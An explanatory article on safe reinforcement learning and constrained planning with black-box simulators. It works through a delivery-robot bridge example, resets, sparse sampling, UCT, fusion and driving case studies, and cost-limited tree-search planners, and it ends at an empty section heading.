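# Safe reinforcement learning and planning with a black-box simulator: when exploration risk can be avoided

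## The two problems: learning on the real system and planning with a simulator

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Some of the errors can be dangerous. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments, gives the example of a factory robot arm learning to assemble widgets. Early in training, the arm may flail at random and could hit someone working nearby.

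Safe reinforcement learning aims to keep such harm below a limit. How hard this is depends largely on where the agent makes its mistakes. A robot arm that learns on the factory floor can injure a worker, but if it practises in a simulator, a program that imitates the real system, the same mistake hurts nobody. Ray, Achiam and Amodei observed in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that simulators had made most of reinforcement learning's successes possible. They still expected a shift towards training in the real world, because good simulators are hard to build for very complex systems and for anything that involves people.

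Planning with a simulator and learning on the real system are separate problems, but both involve exploration, which means taking actions to learn what they do. It is easy to mistake a result about one for a result about the other.

### Rewards, costs and limits

Both problems can be described as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each possible next state for every state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each situation, or a probability for each possible action.

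A delivery robot at a fork can take a road or a bridge over a ravine. The road always gets it to the customer and earns a reward of 4. The bridge is quicker and earns 10 if the robot crosses, but nothing if it falls. The states are the fork, the customer's door and the bottom of the ravine. The bridge is either sound, with a 0.02 chance of a fall, or rotten, with a 0.5 chance, and the robot does not know which.

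An agent that only maximises expected reward will always take this bridge, because crossing earns more per trip on average than the road's 4, whether the bridge is sound (9.8) or rotten (5). It would keep crossing even if half of all crossings ended in the ravine.

The usual remedy is a second signal, the cost, which measures harm, together with a limit on how much of it a policy may incur. An MDP with such a limit is a constrained MDP, or CMDP. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace the idea to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. The agent has to find the policy that solves this problem:

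maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]
subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and the cost at step t, and E is the average over all random outcomes when the agent follows the policy. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less, and d is the cost limit. A violation means exceeding the limit or, in stricter versions of the problem, entering a forbidden state at all.

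For the robot, let a fall cost 1 and everything else 0. The robot can fall only once, so without discounting its expected cost is its probability of falling, and d = 0.05 allows a 5% risk. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2020) studies problems of this kind. It defines risk as the probability of ever reaching a failure state, which the agent cannot leave, and caps that risk at a threshold.

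Penalizing the robot for falling can work, but someone has to choose the right penalty. With a penalty of 110 per fall, the robot prefers the bridge to the road exactly when the chance of falling is below 5%. If the reward for a crossing rises from 10 to 20 and the penalty stays the same, the robot accepts bridges with a risk of up to 12%. Ray and colleagues argue that, in general, no formula turns a safety requirement into the correct penalty before training, and that a fixed penalty does nothing to keep the agent safe while it is still learning. With a constraint, the designer sets the safety requirement directly. In OpenAI's example of a self-driving car, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training then adjusts the penalty until the car meets it.

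A designer can also limit things other than the expected total cost. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven common formulations. One caps the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. Another, much stricter, requires the cost to stay under a threshold at every step with probability 1.

The choice matters because policies may be random. Suppose the bridge is rotten and the limit applies to the expected total. The best policy then takes the bridge on a random one in ten trips. Its overall risk is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, just within the limit, and its average reward is 4.1 instead of 4. The limit allows this policy even though the robot has a 50% chance of being destroyed each time it takes the bridge. The bridge example therefore uses a stricter rule that applies the limit to each crossing, after the robot has picked its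 route, so that choosing routes at random cannot average the risk down. This is the every-step formulation that Wachi and colleagues describe, if the cost of an action is its chance of causing a fall.

### Four kinds of access

How an agent can find out what its actions do depends on its access to the system.

In the easiest case it already has the probabilities, and there is nothing left to explore. Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024), in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, call the search for a good policy here a purely computational problem, not a statistical one. The standard tool for small CMDPs is linear programming. As Kushwaha and colleagues explain, the unknowns are how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, and both the total reward and the total cost are weighted sums of those frequencies. The one-in-ten lottery solves a tiny program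 of this kind, whose only unknown is the share of trips that go over the bridge. In a large state space the program becomes too big to solve, so people use the known model as a simulator instead.

With a black-box simulator, the agent submits a state and an action and receives a sampled next state, a reward and a cost, but not the probabilities behind them. In the least restrictive version, called a generative model, the agent may query any state and action. Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, write that this "removes the need for exploration". They mean only that the agent can query a state without first having to reach it. It still has to draw samples, often a great many.

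Yin, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning*, call this random access and point out that it is difficult in practice because the agent has to know which states exist. For example, a query about a robot arm needs physically possible positions and velocities, and a query about a video game needs an image that could be a frame of that game.

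Their own work uses a weaker form, local access, in which the agent can return only to states it has already visited. Most simulators can support this, since a program can save its state and reload it. Returning to a chosen earlier state is called a reset. Yin and colleagues reset the simulator to the states whose estimated values were most uncertain. On Deep Sea, a test problem that yields no reward without systematic exploration, many of their agents solved the task easily with these resets but earned zero reward without them.

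An agent learning on the real system cannot undo its actions. Yin and colleagues describe online access as the protocol that most algorithms use and the one that resembles learning in the real world. It lets the agent start again from an initial state, but even that can be unrealistic, since a robot that falls into a ravine may have to be replaced. Conventional algorithms also assume that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Wachi and colleagues note that this assumption fails wherever an agent cannot recover from a catastrophic action.

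A simulator has two separate advantages. Resets can reduce the amount of data needed, and mistakes do no harm outside the computer. Only the second matters in the bridge example. Every trip begins at the same fork, so a simulator that could only restart the trip would work as well as one that allows any query.

Simulators also differ in whether they are the task itself or a proxy for it, and Liu and colleagues give an example of each. An Atari simulator is the game itself, so a policy that wins in it has succeeded at the real task. The driving simulator CARLA is a proxy for real roads, so a policy that is safe in CARLA is safe on the road only to the extent that CARLA resembles real roads.

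### When a violation counts as harm

An agent can break its limit inside a search, during training or in final use.

Some agents search before every move by simulating many possible futures from the current state. *Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný et al., 2024) presents a planner of this type, which needs only a simulator that it can sample from. The planner grows a tree of simulated histories until its time runs out, plays one action, observes the new state, updates the remaining cost limit and begins the next search. During the search, it gives a bonus to actions that it has seldom tried, but it sets this bonus to zero when it chooses the action to play. A simulated fall harms nobody and improves the planner's estimate of the cost of crossing the bridge.

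If the agent takes a gamble with an even chance of costing C, the gamble adds at least C/2 to the expected cost of its policy, whether or not it wins. The update of the limit must therefore count the risk of crossing a rotten bridge even after the robot has crossed safely.

Whether violations during training do harm depends on where the training happens. *C-MCTS* (2023) describes a method that gathers trajectories in a high-fidelity simulator at different levels of constraint satisfaction and uses them to train a "safety critic" that predicts costs. Once deployed, the critic steers the search away from unsafe states. The bad trajectories are useful because the critic needs examples of danger to learn to predict it, but on a real system each of them would be an accident. Ray and colleagues likewise write that dangerous trials are "usually not concerning" when all the training happens in a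 simulator, but may be catastrophic when it does not.

When the trained policy is used on the real system, any violation causes harm, however the agent learned. Violations during training also count if the agent learns on the real system, but not if it learns in a simulator.

An agent can also combine the two settings. The agent in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) learns on the real system and also trains in a model that it fits to the data it has collected. It may try unsafe behaviour freely in the model. On the real system, the policy πₙ that it runs in episode n must have an expected cost of at most d, for every one of the N learning episodes. Poor reward is acceptable during learning as long as the agent stays within this limit.

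The two problems are somewhat harder to tell apart in experiments, because researchers mostly use simulators, where failures do little harm, to test methods meant for safe learning on real systems. Safety Gym, for example, runs on a physics engine, and the fragile "vases" that its robots must not touch are simulated blocks. Such a benchmark counts simulated violations because they stand in for real ones. A simulated robot hitting a simulated object can therefore be a harmless source of information in one paper and the main failure reported in another.

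### Two meanings of "safe"

García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, defined safe reinforcement learning as learning policies in problems where it is important to respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". This definition covers two different goals. One is a final policy that is safe, regardless of any violations during learning. The other is safety throughout learning, which is what safe exploration means on a real system.

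Later authors use the term in both ways. Kushwaha and colleagues define the goal as satisfying the constraints in both training and deployment. Wachi and colleagues describe a line of work, aimed at planetary exploration and medical treatment, that requires safety at every step, even while the agent learns. Liu and colleagues instead study strict feasibility, which requires the policy that the algorithm returns at the end to have zero constraint violation. The samples used to find that policy come from a simulator, and violations in them do not count.

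Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) report in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* that many benchmarks compare algorithms by the reward and cost of the policy after training. Ray and colleagues had proposed also measuring the cost rate, which is the total cost during training divided by the number of steps.

The cost rate is an improvement, but Ray and colleagues concede that a long run can average away early damage. Suppose a company sends robots over a rotten bridge 40 times, loses 20 of them, and then uses the road for 960 trips without losing any more. The cost rate per trip is 20/1000, or 0.02, which is below a limit of 0.05.

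Eckel and colleagues measure the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps as a share of the run's length, and report it separately for each third of training. This distinguishes an agent that goes deep into a forbidden zone from one that only touches its edge, even when their total costs are similar. The measure suits harms that build up over time, but it would add little in the ravine case, where a run can contain only one unsafe step.

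### The bridge with and without a simulator

The robot at the fork has a permitted risk of 0.05. It should cross a sound bridge and avoid a rotten one, so it only needs to determine which kind this one is.

If the robot has a simulator that reproduces the bridge faithfully, which is a large assumption in practice, it can quickly judge whether the bridge is sound or rotten. It simulates 40 crossings and counts the falls. A sound bridge, with a fall rate of 0.02, produces 0.8 falls on average, and a rotten one, with a fall rate of 0.5, produces 20. The cut-off is a fall rate of 0.26, halfway between the two, so the robot treats the bridge as sound if it counts 10 falls or fewer and as rotten if it counts 11 or more.

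Hoeffding's bound limits the chance of a misleading sample. For n independent trials with outcomes between 0 and 1, the probability that the average exceeds its true mean by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²), and the same limit applies to falling below the mean by t or more. Here n is 40 and t is 0.24, the distance from either true rate to the cut-off. The bound is exp(−4.608), or just under 0.01, so the robot misjudges either bridge less than 1% of the time. The actual error rates are lower still, since a rotten bridge produces 10 falls or fewer with a probability of about 0.1%, and the opposite mistake almost never happens.

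The test destroys no robots. Even if the bridge is rotten, the chance that the robot misjudges it and then falls on its first real crossing is below 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5%.

Without the simulator, the robot can learn about the bridge only by crossing it. If it gives the two cases equal probability, its first crossing carries a risk of 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.26. (This equals the cut-off because both are midpoints.) That is more than five times the permitted risk, so the robot takes the road. It learns nothing about the bridge from doing so, so on the second trip the calculation gives 0.26 again and it takes the road again. If the bridge is sound, the robot loses 5.8 in expected reward on every trip and never observes anything that would reveal the loss.

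Five crossings without a fall would lower the agent's estimate of the risk to 0.036, which is under the limit. Four would leave it at 0.0505, just over. But the agent can't make even the first crossing without breaking the limit. Running the 40-crossing test on the real bridge would be even worse, because a rotten bridge would destroy 20 robots on average.

The deadlock depends on how one reads the limit. If the limit applied to the expected cost of each trip before the robot picks its route, the robot could choose the bridge at random with probability 0.1 on each trip. Its risk per trip would then stay within 0.05 even if the bridge were rotten, and it would make its five crossings in about 50 trips if it did not fall first. The stricter rule does not allow this random choice, so the robot needs information from a source other than the bridge, such as an engineer's inspection report. More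 trips along the road cannot provide that information. The argument that safe learning needs outside help starts from this kind of deadlock.

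## The case for doing all the exploring in a simulator

The robot at the fork could not test the real bridge without breaking its limit, but 40 simulated crossings gave it the information it needed. More generally, a simulated crash harms nobody, the agent can repeat it any number of times, and engineers can stop the program to see what went wrong. If a simulator can reproduce a dangerous trial, there seems to be no good reason to run it anywhere else.

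Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that common exploration methods make no attempt to avoid danger. These methods either pick an action at random now and then or treat untried actions as promising. A more sophisticated agent, which follows one exploratory plan over many steps, could do even more damage. Designers can rule out particular disasters by hand, for example by programming a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could list everything that might go wrong for an agent that runs a power grid. In a simulator, designers don't need that list beforehand, because the agent can discover the disasters by causing them, provided that the simulator reproduces them.

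However, they expect that some real exploration will probably always be necessary, since no simulator captures every complex situation perfectly. They suggest that an agent could learn about danger in simulation and then explore more cautiously in the real world. The stronger view is that, with a good enough simulator, the agent can finish exploring before it acts on the real system.

### More than a harmless crash

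Simulators also allow more practice than any real system does. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) says that reinforcement learning for cars needs "far more experience than can safely be collected on real roads". The agents in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) trained on 20 billion steps of a tenth of a second each, or about 63 years of continuous driving. Many copies of a simulator can run at once, and ten thousand of them running at the speed of real traffic would get through 63 years of driving in a little over two days.

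A simulator can also make rare events common. Suppose a car learning on the road meets a pedestrian stepping out in front of it once every 100,000 km. A simulator can begin every run with that event. If the car hits 20 pedestrians in 1,000 of these runs, its collision rate is about 2%, which corresponds to one collision per 5 million km of ordinary driving. Measuring that rate on the road would take tens of millions of kilometres. However, the conversion needs the true frequency of the event, which has to come from real roads.

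Finally, resets help engineers study a crash by letting them replay it, which they can't do on a real road. They can restart from a second before the crash, with the brakes applied earlier or the road wet, and find out what would have prevented it.

### What resets are worth

Yin and colleagues tested their resets on Deep Sea, a problem that shows how much an agent can gain from returning to a chosen state. The agent starts in the top left corner of a grid and moves down one row per step, either left or right. The only large reward is in the bottom right corner, and the agent reaches it only by going right every time. Each move right also carries a small penalty, which discourages the agent from going that way.

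With 50 rows, an agent that moves at random succeeds once in 2⁵⁰ attempts, or about once in 10¹⁵. If it could always restart from the furthest point it had reached on the correct path, it would need two tries per row on average, or about 100 in total.

Real agents do not know which path is correct, so Yin and colleagues used uncertainty as a guide. They still began one episode in ten at the normal start. One agent, which keeps an ensemble of value estimates, scored significantly above zero within 300,000 simulator queries even without resets, but it too scored much higher with them.

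The gains varied more on other tasks. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where points come only after a long series of specific actions, resets raised a simple agent above the average human score of 4,753. They also helped in PrivateEye but made no clear difference in Venture, where rewards come more often. In Pitfall, the agents failed to score with or without them. Two agents that had to swing up and balance a pole learned about equally fast with or without resets, until the researchers made the rewards sparser. Resets seem to help mainly when the agent has trouble reaching the informative states.

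There is also a theoretical reason to want them. Many learning methods keep a set of candidate value functions, each of which predicts the total reward that will follow an action, and discard those that fit the data badly. Random outcomes make the fit hard to judge. Crossing the rotten bridge earns 10 or 0 with equal probability, so the correct prediction is 5. After any single crossing, that prediction is off by 5, so its squared error is 25. A wrong prediction of 0 for an action that always earns 5 has the same squared error.

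An agent with resets can return to the same state, repeat the same action many times and compare each prediction with the average result. The error of the correct prediction then shrinks towards zero, while the error of the wrong one stays at 25. SimGolf, an algorithm by Mhammedi and colleagues, does this for every state it passes through. They prove that it finds a policy within ε of the best one, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of samples of the order of

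H⁵ · C_cov² · log(|Q|/δ) / ε⁴

up to smaller logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps in an episode and |Q| is the number of candidates. C_cov, the coverability, is small when a single spread of states and actions can adequately cover whatever any policy visits. The number of states does not appear in the formula, so the result applies to problems with images as inputs. Accuracy is expensive, since halving ε multiplies the bound by 16.

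The proof needs only one of the candidates to be correct. Earlier methods for this class of problems worked without resets but needed much stronger assumptions about the candidates. Mhammedi and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that no method without resets can do as well under the weaker assumption. SimGolf is impractical to run because in every round it has to find the most optimistic candidate that still fits the data. Their second algorithm, RVFS, avoids that search but needs stronger assumptions about the problem.

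### Sparse sampling: try everything, but only a few times

An agent can also use a simulator to choose its next move without first learning a policy for every situation. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002) showed in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* that a black-box simulator is enough for this, even with infinitely many states.

From the current state, the planner asks the simulator for C sampled outcomes of each available action. Each outcome is a new state, and the planner samples every action C times from there too, until the tree of simulated futures is H steps deep. It gives the states at the bottom a value of zero and works its way back up. The value of an action is its reward plus the discounted average value of the C states it led to, and the value of a state is that of its best action:

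V̂ₕ(s) = maxₐ [ R(s,a) + γ · (1/C) · Σ V̂ₕ₋₁(s′) ]

Here h is the number of steps left to look ahead, R(s,a) is the reward for action a in state s, and the sum runs over the C sampled next states s′. The planner takes the action with the highest estimate at the top of the tree.

With A actions, the planner makes on the order of (AC)^H simulator calls. For A = 2, C = 10 and H = 3, it makes 20 calls from the current state, 400 from the 20 states it reaches and 8,000 from the next 400, for a total of 8,420. The total doesn't depend on the number of states, which can be infinite. Small samples are enough because the planner only has to estimate an average. Ten simulated crossings give a rough estimate of a crossing's value, even though they show little about where in the ravine a robot might land.

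Kearns and colleagues prove that, for any ε, some choice of C and H keeps the planner's total reward within ε of the best possible from every state. Meeting this guarantee can take an extremely large amount of computation. For example, with two actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and a discount factor of 0.9, no policy can earn more than 10 in total. For a result within 1 of the best, the formulas in their theorem give a depth H of 79 and a C of about 55 billion samples per action, so (AC)^H is larger than 10⁸⁷⁰. In practice, a user would choose C and H to fit the available computing time and give up the guarantee.

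No planner that can only query the simulator can avoid the exponential growth in every case. The proof uses a binary tree of depth H with one reward at a random leaf. Finding that leaf takes on the order of 2^H calls.

Sparse sampling tries each action equally often at every state in the tree, however badly the action has done so far, so it could not be run on real robots at a ravine. In the example with two actions, 4,210 of the 8,420 simulator calls test the worse action at some state, all before the agent makes its first real move.

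### UCT: return to what looks good, but never stop checking

A planner that treats good and bad actions alike wastes a lot of computation. If it could rule out half the actions at every level of a search 20 levels deep, it would do about a millionth of the work. *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006) introduced UCT, an algorithm that tries to get some of this reduction by sampling promising actions more often. UCT is a form of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which plans by growing a tree of simulated futures and averaging their results.

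The algorithm repeats four phases until its time runs out. Selection starts at the current state and follows the existing tree downwards, choosing one action at each state. Expansion adds a new state to the tree when the path leaves it. Simulation continues from the new state, often with random actions, until the episode ends or reaches a depth limit. Backpropagation then uses the total reward to update the average reward and visit count of every action along the path. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average reward.

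The selection rule comes from the bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. In state s, UCT picks the action a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c · √( ln N(s) / N(s,a) )

where Q(s,a) is the action's average result so far, N(s) is the number of visits to the state, N(s,a) is the number of times the planner has tried the action there, and c sets the strength of exploration. The second term is a bonus for actions that the planner has rarely tried.

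Suppose that results at the fork run from 0 to 1 and already include a penalty for falling. The planner has simulated the road 90 times, with an average of 0.8, and the bridge 10 times, with an average of 0.3. If c is √2, the road scores 0.8 + 0.32 = 1.12 and the bridge scores 0.3 + 0.96 = 1.26. The next simulated trip goes over the bridge, even though its results so far suggest it is much worse. If the bridge's average stays at 0.3, the planner simulates crossing it four times in a row before going back to the road.

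UCT never stops trying any action. Kocsis and Szepesvári prove that the number of times it tries each one grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of trials. These repeated trials protect the planner against an unlucky start, in which a good action does badly on its first few trials. On a real system, they would mean returning to the dangerous bridge repeatedly. UCT's rule for choosing actions also has no cost limit, so a search that must obey one needs an additional mechanism.

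For problems with a fixed number of steps, "Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning" proves that the error of UCT's estimated value shrinks like log(n)/n after n simulated episodes, and that the probability of choosing a wrong action falls to zero. In the paper's tests on random game trees with two moves per turn, the number of episodes UCT needed grew roughly like 2^(D/2), where D is the depth of the tree, while the number of leaves grows like 2^D. At depth 20, that is about a thousand episodes for a tree with about a million leaves, apart from constant factors.

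The proof gives no useful bound on how long convergence may take in the worst case. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) gives a simple example of a hard case. An agent walks along a chain of D steps and may leave at any point. Leaving at once earns almost the maximum reward of 1, and leaving later earns less, but walking to the end earns the full 1. Every early sample makes going further look like a mistake, so UCT spends nearly all its time on the early exits.

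Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an oversight in the original proof. They derive a lower bound on how often UCT must visit each point of the chain before it first reaches the end. If UCT has visited one point m times, it must have visited the previous point at least exp(m/2D²) times. For a chain of 16 steps, a separate doubling argument shows that UCT must visit the point two steps in at least 8,192 times. It must then visit the point one step in at least e¹⁶ times, or about 8.9 million, and the start at least e^17,355 times, a number with more than 7,500 digits. Checking every path through a binary tree of that depth would take only 65,536 runs. They prove a similar but less extreme result for the search rule in the Go program AlphaGo and its successors, assuming that their neural networks give the search no useful guidance.

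UCT nevertheless worked well in Go with a limited number of simulations per move, and *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) points out that the worst-case results do not explain why. Presumably few real problems are built like the chain, with good evidence against the best path at every step. Coquelin and Munos also describe a version with larger bonuses that is safe against the trap, but the bound it guarantees grows exponentially with depth, and it adapts less well to easy problems.

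Another reason to question UCT's selection rule is that it limits how often a planner tries bad actions. This limit suits bandit problems, where a gambler loses money on every bad machine. In a simulator, a bad trial uses only computing time, and only the action that the agent finally plays matters. A planner might therefore do better by trying bad actions more often than UCT does. In *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, Domshlak and Feldman argue that UCT is unlikely to be the best choice for agents that plan one decision at a time.

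### From simulated plasma to a real tokamak

Nuclear fusion provides one of the clearest successes of simulated exploration. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that confines a very hot plasma with magnetic fields, and its controller must keep adjusting the coils that produce those fields. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a neural network to do this in a simulator. They then ran it without further training on TCV, a real tokamak in Switzerland, where it adjusted all 19 coils 10,000 times per second.

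In the basic test, the researchers wanted to keep the electric current in the plasma within 5 kiloamperes of its target and the plasma's boundary within 2 cm. The typical errors were 0.62 kiloamperes and 0.75 cm. Other controllers trained the same way produced several plasma shapes that were more difficult to produce. One of these controllers kept two separate plasmas in the vessel for the whole 200-millisecond test.

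The simulator needed careful preparation. Degrave and colleagues added the delays, measurement noise and voltage errors of the real equipment. During training they varied properties such as the plasma's pressure and electrical resistance so that the controller would not depend on one exact setting. When the simulated plasma entered conditions in which the simulator was known to be unreliable, they ended the run and penalized the controller, so it learned to avoid those conditions. They enforced operating limits, such as the maximum current in a coil, in the same way. The controller could reach these limits in training without straining a real coil.

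This is strong evidence that an agent can do all its own exploring in simulation and still work on hardware. But the project also relied on real experience. The researchers used data from earlier experiments to decide how much to vary the plasma's properties, and a conventional controller created each plasma before the neural network took over. People had already learned a great deal about the machine's behavior, and much of that knowledge went into the simulator.

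### Self-play driving

Driving is harder to simulate because other road users react. One way to simulate them is self-play, in which the agent trains in traffic made up of copies of itself. *TerraZero* (2026) describes the result as an automatic curriculum, since the surrounding traffic becomes more competent as the agent improves.

The best-known example is Gigaflow, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues presented in 2025. According to *SHRED* (2026), it trained a single policy for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in massively parallel simulation, without human demonstrations. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* reports that the resulting drivers covered more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents (collisions or departures from the road).

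A learner on real roads could hardly have reached that level without many accidents. But the 3 million kilometres were simulated too, and the evaluation used self-play, so the figure does not show how the policy would cope with human drivers. *TerraZero* adds that Gigaflow trained entirely on synthetic maps, with the same dynamics for all road users. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes an attempt to reproduce the approach with different software, in the hope of eventually using it in the Estonian city of Tartu, but the resulting models did not reach Gigaflow's performance.

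*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) tests how a driving policy performs outside the simulator it trained in. A teacher policy trained by self-play corrected a student policy in simulated traffic, and the researchers then adapted the student's perception to realistic images. On HUGSIM, a benchmark with such images, the student scored 14.6 points higher than a policy trained only to imitate recorded driving, and 3.1 points higher than a student trained the same way but with only one learning car per run.

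One example suggests why practice helped. When the car in front slowed to a stop, the self-play student braked and then steered around it, but the imitator did not. According to the paper, recorded driving contains too few of the dangerous moments just before such a stop, while agents in self-play often get into them and have to find a way out. However, HUGSIM is also a simulator, so the student had not yet driven on a real road.

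## Planning under a cost limit with tree search

A planner can simulate a robot falling into the ravine a thousand times without harming anyone, and still send the real robot across the rotten bridge. UCT would do this because it has no cost limit and crossing the bridge has a higher average reward than taking the road.

An obvious fix is to estimate the cost of each action during the search and forbid any action whose estimate exceeds the limit. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018) tried this as a baseline in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs*, and it did badly. In one test problem, Rocksample, a rover on a grid has to collect good rocks and leave bad ones. Using the rock sensor cost 1, as did any action with a negative reward, and the limit on the total was 1. On the smallest map, the baseline's average cost was 12.74.

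Most early simulations broke the limit whichever action they began with, because the planner was still exploring and made mistakes later in the simulation. It therefore ruled out every action and fell back on picking one at random. A cost estimate from free exploration includes these mistakes, so a workable method has to separate them from the danger of the action being tested.

### Why the best policy may be random

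When the limit applies to the expected total cost, the best policy for the planner to find in the rotten bridge example is the lottery that crosses on one trip in ten. On a graph with expected cost on the horizontal axis and expected reward on the vertical axis, the road is the point (0, 4), the bridge is the point (0.5, 5), and every random mixture of the two lies on the straight line between them. The lottery is the best policy because it is the point where this line reaches the cost limit, (0.05, 4.1).

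Larger problems need little randomness. Lee and colleagues cite a known result that an optimal policy with K cost limits has to randomise at most K times, so with a single limit one random choice is enough. Some planners never randomise. They earn slightly less reward, but suit a designer who does not want a robot's survival to depend on a random choice.

The line on the graph has a slope of 2, so each extra unit of expected cost allows two more units of reward. Planners differ mainly in how they find the right point on the line. RAMCP and RAlph compute the mixture directly, CC-POMCP searches for the slope, and Threshold UCT stores the whole line.

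### A linear program over the sampled tree

RAMCP, which Chatterjee and colleagues introduced in 2018, builds its tree with ordinary UCT and ignores cost until the tree is finished. It then solves a linear program over the tree, like those used for small CMDPs. The program starts with a probability of 1 at the root, splits it among the actions, and splits each action's share among its outcomes according to their likelihood. The solution is the split among actions that gives the most reward while keeping the total cost within the limit.

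The program covers only the futures in the tree, so it stays manageable even if the full problem has billions of states. But the search that built the tree was guided by reward, and as Kurečka and colleagues point out, the program then has to find a safe plan in data collected without regard to safety. If the safe routes offer little reward, the search may hardly have sampled them.

RAlph, the planner of Brázdil and colleagues, keeps the linear program and adds a predictor in the style of the game-playing program AlphaZero. The predictor learns from repeated episodes to estimate, for every state, the future reward, the risk of a later failure and how promising each action is. The planner can therefore stop a simulated future early and still estimate the risk beyond that point. During training, RAlph adds some randomness to its choices, then adjusts the probabilities to bring the estimated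 risk back under the limit. When no mixture in the tree meets the limit, it aims for the lowest risk it can find.

The two planners, RAMCP and RAlph, were tested in mazes with gold and traps for 1,000 episodes each. In a maze with 1,136 states, a permitted risk of 0.1 and 100 simulations per move, RAMCP lost its robot in 65% of episodes and earned 93 on average, while RAlph lost its robot in 0.1% and earned 282. With 500 simulations per move, RAMCP still lost its robot in 41% of episodes. In a maze with about 6.5 million states, RAMCP ran out of time, while RAlph earned 1,311 at a risk of 0.062. In a gambling game with a permitted risk of 0.05, RAMCP went broke in 23% of episodes and RAlph in 3.5%.

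RAlph had the advantage of training beforehand, which took 73 seconds on 23 parallel threads for the maze with 1,136 states. Even with training included, it created less than a third as many tree nodes as RAMCP in that maze.

A strict limit can also make the search smaller, since the planner doesn't need to explore the consequences of actions it will never take. In the 1,136-state maze, RAlph created about 8 million nodes when the permitted risk was zero and 43 million when it had no limit. In the largest maze, however, it created more nodes at zero risk (108 million) than without a limit (54 million).

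In one small maze, the robot could not step towards the gold without some chance of slipping into a trap. With a permitted risk of zero, and after some tuning, RAlph found the only safe way to reach the gold, which was to walk in circles until a random slip carried the robot to the right square.

### A price on cost

CC-POMCP, the main method of Lee and colleagues, charges the planner for cost during the search itself. It needs only a black-box simulator, and it also works when the agent has imperfect observations of its state, a setting known as a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. The search scores each action by

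(average reward) − λ · (average cost) + (bonus for rarely tried actions)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost. After each simulation, the planner raises λ if the estimated cost of its current best action is above the limit and lowers it if that cost is below.

Suppose the penalty per unit of cost starts at 1. The rotten bridge then scores 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 and beats the road's 4, but its cost of 0.5 is above the limit, so the penalty rises. At a penalty of 3, the bridge scores 3.5 and the planner chooses the road. The road has zero cost, so the penalty falls again. It settles near 2, the slope of the line, where both routes score 4.

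A fixed penalty per unit of cost can't produce the random mix of bridge and road, because any penalty below 2 leads to the bridge every time and any penalty above 2 leads to the road every time. CC-POMCP therefore chooses at random among the actions whose scores are almost tied, with probabilities that make the expected cost equal to the limit. In a small problem where every non-random policy either broke the limit or earned less reward than was possible within it, CC-POMCP converged to the best random policy.

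On the smallest Rocksample map, CC-POMCP earned a reward of 11.36 at a cost of 0.79. CALP, a solver with access to the full model, earned 12.77. On the next map, CALP's policy exceeded the cost limit of 1, while CC-POMCP's cost was 0.56. CC-POMCP also stayed within the limit on a map with 7.4 million states.

In the video game Pong, the agent played worse as the cost limit tightened. Lee and colleagues assigned a cost to moving the paddle away from the centre of the screen. With a limit too high to constrain it, the agent won 21–0. With a limit of 50, it won by an average of 20.7 to 2.8, with a cost of 49.95. With a limit of 30, it drew, with a cost of 30.40. With a limit of 20, it lost by 20.1 to 2.2 and still exceeded the limit, with a cost of 25.36.

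The Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight on cost, can take a long time to settle. Until it does, the search collects data about policies that are too cautious or too risky, and Kurečka and colleagues attribute much of CC-POMCP's poor performance in their own tests to this. *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent* (2022) extends CC-POMCP to continuous actions and observations. It reports that passing simulated costs up the tree made the policies overly conservative, even though safe actions were available further down. The simple baseline has a similar problem, because costs incurred during exploration make a good action look dangerous.

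### Carrying the allowance forward

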